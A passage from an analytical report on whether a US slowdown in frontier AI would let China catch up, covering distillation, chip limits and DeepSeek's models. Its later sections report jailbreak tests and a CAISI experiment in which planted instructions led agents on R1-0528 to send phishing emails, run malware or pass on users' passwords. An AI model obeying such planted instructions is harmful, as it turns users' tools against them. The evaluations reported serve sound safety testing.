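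The chips stayed at OpenAI rather than going to rivals, and almost all of them stayed busy, so the restriction slowed OpenAI's research less than the fall in Astra work suggests. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* put it, "The compute moved rather than stopped." The leakage rate does not capture this kind of shift within a company. Work on a weaker model is probably less dangerous than work on Astra, but what researchers learn from it can help them build Astra's successors.

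OpenAI made the measurement itself, and it covers one week and one type of training. It also concerns a restriction on a single model, and researchers could switch to other models the same day. A limit on all capability research would leave them fewer alternatives.

### Moving staff and compute to safety work

Both companies say they have moved resources to safety, which is the form of slowing that Fist and colleagues prefer. In August, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to systems that monitor its models, but he did not say how much. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers, and said it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is much less than 20 per cent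 of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's chips, for example, monitoring would use another 5 per cent.

OpenAI's record is a reason to wait for evidence that such transfers last. In 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to the team led by Sutskever and Leike. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise, and the company disbanded the team within a year of announcing it.

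Anthropic's announcement mostly concerns staff. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November 2026, and that at least 100 more are now following, including some senior team leaders. The first group came mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). Anthropic therefore reduced its work on capabilities without sending anyone to a competitor. The reduction is only partial, as Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some of the lost time.

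A transfer like this keeps researchers from joining rivals only if they accept the new work. Some may welcome it, particularly those who joined Anthropic because of its caution. Others may prefer to build stronger models and leave for a company that will let them, as some OpenAI researchers did when they lost compute for their projects. Zeki compiled its data in August, so the data can't show whether the people Anthropic moved have stayed.

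## Whether a US slowdown would give China the lead

If a law slowed every American developer equally, none could take customers, staff or chips from another, and the main remaining fear would be that China moves ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls China the only other country with talented, well-funded companies trying to reach the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's argument that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". His assumption that each month of delay uses up some of the lead is right only if Chinese companies would keep their present speed with nobody ahead of them.

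### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI models' ability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Other measurements show a similar gap but differ on the trend. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder thought the agency probably had a political agenda, and noted that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a British government study that found the gap was narrowing. The best Chinese open-weight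 models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, said early in 2026 that the gap might be widening, but in June he said that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable before early 2027.

Some of this disagreement comes from timing, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows again with the next American release. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only slightly less capable than the newest American models, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. It added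 that OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the Chinese companies, though Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models.

Most published gaps also measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level is a separate question, and that the answer depends on assumptions about the follower's chips, its talent and how much AI speeds up research. Deciding whether to slow down requires an estimate of that time, which nobody can measure. Anthropic made a forecast of this kind in June, when it said that many other companies might match Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

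Public release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months for this, which makes the lead about nine months. For example, by early October a Chinese model nearly equalled Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws. On that skill, China was at most four months behind counting from June, when Mythos went on general sale, and at most eight counting from February, when Anthropic first had the model.

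### What Chinese companies gain by following

In late 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of how a US slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It took its measure of the US lead from Epoch AI and its estimate of China's dependence on America from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It also drew on work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought on how a slowdown might work.

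The analysis rests on an analogy to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with much less effort. Similarly, a developer a few months behind the frontier can distil the leader's models, adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, and buy training data and practice environments for a fraction of their original price. It can also read what the leader's researchers publish, hear their gossip, or steal their secrets.

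Distillation is the best-documented of these. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that trains on another model's finished solutions skips much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

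Much of this copying has targeted coding ability. In the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, one company's attempts to copy Claude's coding made up about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. ChinaTalk explains that code is easy to learn from because a developer can run it to see whether it works, even if the American company hides the model's reasoning. Coding also matters more than most skills because AI research is largely software work, so a model that codes well can help build its successor.

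The Institute for Progress estimates how much distillation helps Chinese developers, starting from compute. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. From evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model, the institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lead that Epoch AI measures.

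Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the institute's figures imply that one doubling is worth 3.25 months and that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as quadrupling their compute would. That is plausible. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho guesses from different and patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap between the two countries could almost double without distillation.

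These estimates are uncertain, however. The 13 months depend on the figure of 16, and other counts are lower. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent, a ratio of about 5. That ratio would predict a lead of about eight months at 3.25 months a doubling, which is close to the actual lead and leaves little for distillation to explain. But the Federal Reserve's figures cover each country's whole stock, and the compute available to the leading developers is a better guide to who can train a frontier model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, looked at what the Chinese companies had asked Claude to do and judged the effect "very mixed". ChinaTalk, by contrast, suspects that drafting as a whole is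 worth more than 6.5 months, because that estimate covers only distillation.

### Limits on compute and research

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government or the companies restrict what goes into research, for example by capping compute or limiting the use of AI to automate AI research. American models then improve more slowly, so Chinese companies have less to copy and also slow down, making leakage negative.

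A cut in compute also sets American companies back less than its size suggests, because each further step in ability takes several times more compute than the last. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it by three-quarters would erase the whole 6.5-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions of this kind would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

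This holds best for a cut that keeps American compute at a fixed fraction of what it would have been. A cap that never rose would let China steadily catch up. Chinese compute would have to double twice to erase a 6.5-month lead, or four times if distillation no longer helped. That would take one to two years if it doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for frontier companies. It would probably take longer, because Chinese companies are short of chips.

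The rule is least reliable for limits on automated research. Ho thinks using AI to speed up AI research has had a perhaps noticeable but not game-changing effect so far, and he expects that to change within a few years. Developers with more compute can run more AI researchers, which should widen their lead. The US would give up that extra speed if it limited automated research. If China then automated its research without such a limit, it might narrow the gap much faster than past trends suggest.

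### Holding finished models back

In the other kind of slowdown that ChinaTalk studies, companies continue building at full speed but keep each new model private for longer while they test it. ChinaTalk does not call this pacing, because the abilities of models inside the companies grow as fast as before.

Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind the newest American ones, and that American companies start waiting an extra six months before releasing each model. If Chinese companies depended entirely on copying models that are on sale, they would fall to 13 months behind the newest American models and stay seven months behind the ones on sale. If they didn't depend on copying at all, they would stay seven months behind the newest models and be only one month behind the ones on sale. The truth is somewhere between these cases, so the delay would either widen China's gap with the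 newest American models or leave it unchanged.

Thirteen months is also roughly the lead that American compute alone should produce, so a longer delay would make American products older without pushing China much further back. With a delay of somewhere between 7 and 13 months, Chinese companies could sell models as good as the best that American companies offered the public, and customers would have reason to switch. ChinaTalk accepts that American companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

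A delay before release also would not stop information from leaking through gossip, departing staff and espionage, and a model that exists only inside one company is more valuable to steal. Chinese companies would also keep what they had already collected. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, observes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, the others can distil from the Chinese model instead, although this only spreads abilities that the first developer already has.

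### What current safety rules would cost

Laws that require testing and disclosure cost far less than either of these slowdowns. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of California's and New York's AI safety laws and a similar federal proposal. These mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe and report the results. Alexander estimates that two non-profits that do similar testing spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6.

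Staff at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, personnel and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of training. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next requests. An American model that could have been 10 times the size of China's best would then be about 9.8 times the size. He equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of lead, so a 2 per cent loss would shorten the lead by three to six days.

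He also considered the case where his estimate was ten times too low and ten such rules were in force. Together they would double the cost of training, which would shorten the lead by a little over three months, according to the rule derived from the Institute for Progress. That would hurt, but it is less than half the lead. Safety measures can cost more than 1 per cent. But even if the 20 per cent that OpenAI's monitoring adds applied to everything the company did, it would shorten the lead by less than a month.

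Alexander's figures cover the laws that legislators were debating when he wrote, not the pauses that campaigners and some company leaders have since proposed. He conceded that the worry about China could become relevant if much stronger rules arrived around the time China solved its chip shortage, which he expected to happen in the 2030s. He also thought that selling advanced chips to China would set America back far more than any safety law would.

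### How China might keep going alone

The belief that China would slow down if the US did depends on Chinese companies being followers. That could change if they discover better methods themselves, make enough of their own chips, or steal the technology they now imitate.

Ho, like Bessent, thinks a company cannot overtake the leader by copying it, so one short of compute would need to make new discoveries. Chinese companies have made important discoveries, notably DeepSeek's techniques for running and training models more cheaply. But testing new ideas also takes compute, and most of the largest advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. American companies can copy Chinese discoveries too. Ho concludes that Chinese companies are unlikely to innovate faster, though he doesn't rule out a breakthrough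 that would change this.

Some Chinese executives think copying holds a company back. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House, and believed that distillation helps a company close the gap but makes it "difficult to truly surpass" the leader. If more companies reason like this, an American slowdown would affect them less, because they would rely less on American models. Cutting off their access to those models might even push them towards independence.

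Large companies may already depend less on distillation. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while laboratories inside technology giants can use data from the rest of the business. Its evidence was that Anthropic had not caught any of the giants distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with its models, so some large companies may still distil.

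China is far from being able to replace the chips it gets from abroad with its own. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, measured by total computing power. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire says that Huawei has probably stalled at an older manufacturing process, so it can't improve its chips by packing in more transistors. Memory is also scarce. Only a fifth of the advanced memory made by the Chinese company CXMT is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

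Chinese developers can train on these chips, but with difficulty. Epoch AI finds that the chips' specifications are catching up but that their software is unstable and poorly documented, and it expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports, from interviews in the Chinese industry, that American restrictions may also speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Ho doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years and is much less certain after that. A one-year slowdown therefore would not give China time to solve its chip problem,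 but a ten-year halt might.

If China stole an unreleased American model, it would reach the frontier in days, even if the United States had slowed down by no more than its lead. China would still need enough chips to run the model for many users and to train a better one. But during a pause, the United States would not be developing a better model to retake the lead, so theft would do more damage than if American development had continued at full speed.

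### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States and its allies have stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to foreign data centres and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not get abilities like those of the newest American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes remain open and Washington has loosened its controls on chip sales. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply abroad. The paper's introduction describes China overtaking America, but the detailed version of this second scenario does not.

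The United States doesn't slow down in either scenario. They differ in whether China can obtain American chips and copy American models, which supports ChinaTalk's view that a good part of China's position depends on American technology. By the Institute for Progress's figures, the American lead would be about 13 months without distillation, which agrees with the lower end of Anthropic's range. Restricting China's access to rented chips might lengthen the lead further. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the American rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres will add six months if the government enforces it. There are early signs of an effect. According to VOA, Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, and a person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its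 foreign computing power.

Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. It also doesn't say how much of a 24-month lead would be safe to use for slowing down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, put that question to people in Washington who wanted a larger lead before any slowdown, and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is partly psychological, because people anxious about China can always find another Chinese strength that makes the present lead look too small. Unless they specify how large a lead they need, no lead will be large enough for them to accept a slowdown.

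### How long a slowdown would have to last

A rough calculation gives the required lead a size. Suppose that the two countries had been advancing at the same pace. Let *L* be the American lead in months, *s* the American pace during the slowdown and *c* the Chinese pace, both as fractions of the earlier one. The lead shrinks by *c* − *s* months every month, so it is gone after

*L* / (*c* − *s*)

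months, and it lasts indefinitely if *c* is no greater than *s*. The table uses Epoch AI's average lead of seven months and the nine months that ChinaTalk's adjustment gives. The paces are illustrative.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Months until a 7-month lead is gone | Months until a 9-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | 7 | 9 |
| Stopped | Halved | 14 | 18 |
| Halved | Unchanged | 14 | 18 |
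| Halved | Three-quarters | 28 | 36 |
| Halved | Halved | Never | Never |

The first row is the case Sacks has in mind, and it requires Chinese companies to keep advancing as if the Americans were still ahead of them. If the Americans stopped completely, the Institute for Progress's figures suggest a pace between the first two rows. Chinese companies would need about 13 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped if they lost all the benefit of distillation at once, which is the delay implied by their compute alone. They would need about seven months if the benefit lasted until they caught up. Gan's estimate that a country six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up falls within that range.

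A complete halt by every American developer could end the US lead within about a year, or within four months if it began when the gap was as narrow as the smallest Epoch AI has recorded. A national slowdown to half speed would probably take more than a year to end the lead, and might take several, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. The pauses of 2026 were much smaller. Even if every American company had matched Anthropic's six-week delay and China had not slowed, the lead would have shrunk by at most six weeks.

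Catching up would also not give China a lasting lead. American companies would still have most of the chips, and if they started again, the same advantage that built their lead would begin to rebuild it. To stay ahead, China would need the halt to continue long after it had caught up, or would need to automate its own AI research before the Americans resumed.

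## DeepSeek's 2025 releases as a test of the fear

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. It scored about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. If the fear was justified, DeepSeek should have been close behind the American leaders, its models should have had weaker safeguards, and its success should have pushed other companies to hurry.

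The R1 episode is evidence about how close and how careful a rival was, and about how others reacted to it. It doesn't show what a slowdown would do, because no American developer had slowed down before R1 appeared. Many people nonetheless took R1 as proof that the fear was justified. Soon after the release, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the usual argument against American AI laws, that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, was "absolutely correct".

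### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general language model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, which saves computing power. To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, without showing it worked solutions. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised an early version's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. That version's output mixed Chinese with English and was hard to read, so for R1 the researchers added examples of clear reasoning and a final round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

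The table compares R1 with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was difficult to access from China.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025, set after R1's training | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
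| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was close to o1 on reasoning but well behind it on factual knowledge. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek needed about four months to produce something similar.

That is a short gap, and Amodei (2025) thought it was temporary. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he explained that companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning in this way, and that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Any company with a strong general model could therefore catch up cheaply until the leaders began spending hundreds of millions. He thought V3 was a better guide to DeepSeek's position. DeepSeek had trained it about two months before he wrote, while Anthropic had trained its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to twelve months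 before. He concluded that DeepSeek was close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

DeepSeek's later 2025 models did not repeat R1's feat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested R1, its May update R1-0528 and the August model V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20 per cent more tasks than V3.1.

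### What the training cost covered

Much of the alarm came from the low reported cost of training DeepSeek's models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training of V3 at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later put the extra training that produced R1 at 147,000 hours, or $294,000, which brought the total for the two stages to less than $6 million.

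That figure covers only chip rental for the final training runs, not salaries or the earlier research and experiments. Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because it omitted the research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. That is roughly 170 times the headline cost, although DeepSeek could also use the chips for many other models.

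The figure is credible within its limits. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training compute to V3's size and data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek was still efficient compared with some American companies. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3, took 30.84 million hours on superior chips, 11 times the total DeepSeek reported.

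Amodei argued that V3 was nevertheless no cheaper than people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much to train by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind Sonnet and other leading American models, so it should have cost about an eighth as much. Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight times V3's training cost is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 cost about what the trend predicted or more.

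The conclusion depends on costs falling fourfold a year, a rate Amodei described as a guess. If they had fallen only twofold a year, V3 would have been expected to cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet, and it would have beaten the trend unless Sonnet cost less than about $22 million. Amodei's account is plausible, but it isn't an independent measurement, and he had a commercial reason to play down a competitor.

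The cost matters to the fear because if frontier models were cheap to build, almost anyone could build them and no lead would last long. If V3 was on the existing trend of falling costs, American companies could expect the same savings and would spend them on larger models, so DeepSeek would still need far more chips to keep up. DeepSeek's chief executive seems to have agreed, saying that money had never been the company's problem but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

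### How much DeepSeek owed to American models

R1's closeness to the leading models is less alarming if it came from copying them, since a slower leader would leave less to copy. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and Amodei said he hadn't looked at it. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add on purpose.

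Distillation probably explains less of R1 than of some later Chinese models. Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes a footnote by Amodei saying that o1 showed users only its final answer, whereas R1 showed its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore could not simply collect o1's reasoning and train on it. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek's researchers had also published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. o1 certainly gave them proof that the approach worked at scale, and Amodei described R1 as essentially a replication of o1.

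### DeepSeek's own safety tests

DeepSeek later published a longer account of R1 in *Nature*, with a safety report. The report includes scores the company recorded in April 2025, three months after it released the model. People who downloaded R1 before the report came out did not have this information.

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, including terrorism, self-harm and fraud, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges more than 95 per cent of the time in a sample. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 added to the same questions. Jailbreaks are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

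| Model | Asked directly | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 |

The filter is separate from the model and runs on DeepSeek's service. It compares each question with a list of risky keywords, sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review, and withdraws replies that break any of 11 rules. The figures for Claude, o1 and GPT-4o include whatever filters their developers use, so for a customer of DeepSeek's service the fair comparison is with the filtered R1. The filtered R1 did well in that comparison, although it refused 87 per cent of the jailbreak questions.

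Without the filter, R1 was by far the easiest model to jailbreak. DeepSeek describes R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for direct questions, but under jailbreaks 86 per cent of R1's replies were unsafe, compared with 30 per cent of GPT-4o's. V3 did much better than R1 even though DeepSeek trained both from the same base model, so something in R1's further training seems to have weakened its resistance to jailbreaks. DeepSeek also warned that better reasoning makes harmful plans more workable.

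The report's larger gap is that it measures how often the model answers harmful questions, but not how much the answers would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. It also does not measure whether the model might evade human control. People who fear a careless developer worry most about these dangers.

### What outside testers found

CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a second experiment, CAISI planted malicious instructions where AI agents would find them while carrying out tasks in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on frontier American models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or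 passed on users' passwords.

CAISI is not a neutral judge, since President Trump's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its testers ran the DeepSeek models on their own machines (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). DeepSeek's filter was absent, so the results apply to the downloaded models rather than the company's service. Still, the 94 per cent is close to the 86 per cent that DeepSeek measured for the original R1, so politics does not explain the finding.

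Soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking method on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. R1 complied with all of them. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, was almost as easy to jailbreak, complying with 96 per cent. GPT-4o complied with 86 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36 and an early version of o1 with 26. DeepSeek's own figure for GPT-4o under jailbreaks was 30 per cent, so these tests are better for ranking models than for estimating how often a safeguard fails.

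Anthropic tests whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other that Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no figures, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. On his account, DeepSeek was careless about a danger that had not yet arrived. He said in the same answer that he didn't think models of that time were literally dangerous in this way, but that they might be later in 2025 or in 2026.

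### What open weights do to a safeguard

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the company publishes the weights, only the trained refusals still protect against misuse, and DeepSeek acknowledges that further training can weaken them. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, a filter removed 95 per cent of R1's unsafe replies, but a person with a downloaded copy has no reason to install that filter.

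DeepSeek recommended that other companies offering R1 install a similar filter. That would protect the customers of companies that followed the advice, but it would not stop a criminal who runs the model privately. Publishing the weights had one safety benefit, because it let CAISI and others examine the model without DeepSeek's permission.

Amodei thought that people made too much of the difference between open and closed models. He cared more about how powerful a model was, since a powerful one would be dangerous in China's hands whether it was stolen or downloaded. Willison observed that Amodei's essay on DeepSeek never mentions that the company releases its weights. Amodei may be right about competition between the American and Chinese governments, but open weights are central to the fear of careless companies. A company whose closed model proves dangerous can block the dangerous use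 the same day, but nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have already copied.

### How American companies and officials reacted

In reaction, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in one day because investors thought developers might need fewer chips. The same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, but it had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. So there is clear evidence that OpenAI wanted to look faster, but little evidence that it brought this release forward.

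Spending plans had grown before the panic. Microsoft had announced early in January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion plan the day after R1 appeared, before most investors had noticed the model. Since companies had already planned this spending, DeepSeek can't have been the main reason for it. Amodei predicted that DeepSeek's efficiency would not reduce such budgets, because companies would use any savings to train better models.

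Officials responded mostly with policy on chips and on Chinese models. Amodei said R1 made export controls "even more existentially important" and asked the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell there. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relaxed the restriction in July. The response also included CAISI's evaluation, which found that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

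There is some evidence that American companies did less safety work in the months after R1, but none that DeepSeek was the cause. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testers' time to check new models from months to days. It attributed the cut to competition, but OpenAI already faced Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause doesn't mention DeepSeek or China, but a company that releases open weights with weak refusals is the kind of competitor that could trigger it.

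Anthropic, by contrast, tightened its precautions. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the company was then working at the second level of its safety policy. In May 2025 it introduced the stricter third level for Claude Opus 4, with stronger protections against theft and against the model helping people make biological weapons. The prediction that a rival's success would make others hurry therefore has mixed support. DeepSeek gave American companies and officials a new argument for speed, but the race was already fast and not every developer cut its precautions.

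### Harm since then, and DeepSeek V4

Within days, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. The database held more than a million lines of records, including users' conversations, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. The leak was careless, but it was an ordinary one, of a kind many young companies have had.

By late 2026 there was no well-known case of a DeepSeek model helping cause a disaster or escaping control. The most prominent AI security incident of that year was the break-in by OpenAI's agents. This comparison is biased in DeepSeek's favor, because misuse of a downloaded model leaves no records with the developer, and criminals rarely say which model they used. DeepSeek's 2025 models may also have been too weak to do much damage, as Amodei thought.

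DeepSeek's position had changed by then. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) estimated that the new model was eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested that it was as good as American models only two months old. The estimates differed because they relied on different tests. V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, on public tests that DeepSeek had also reported, but fell far behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

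| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% |

A model may score better on public tests because its developer tuned it for them or because its training data included the questions. Either may have inflated R1's scores in 2025, although R1 did nearly as well on that year's new AIME as on the old one.

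Unlike its predecessors, V4 was cheaper to use than its American equivalents. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35 per cent less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In 2026 V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek thus became a large supplier of cheap models that were some distance behind the frontier.

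DeepSeek was also no longer the obvious Chinese company to watch for dangerous abilities. NIST found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, whereas DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 32 per cent of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 4.6. CAISI's evaluation of V4 covered ability and cost but not safeguards, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has improved on its 94 per cent result from 2025.

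### A test without a slowdown

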